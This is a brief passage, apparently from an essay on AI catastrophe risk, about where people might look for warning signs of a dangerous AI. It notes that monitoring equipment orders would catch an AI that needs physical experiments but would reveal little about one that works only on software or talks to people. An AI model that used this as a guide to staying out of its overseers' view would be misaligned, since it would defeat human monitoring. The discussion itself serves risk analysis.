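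The distinction affects where people trying to prevent a catastrophe might look for warning signs. Checking who orders unusual equipment, and why, could give warning of an AI that needed to test a new law or build a new machine, but would reveal very little about an AI that only worked on software or talked to people.
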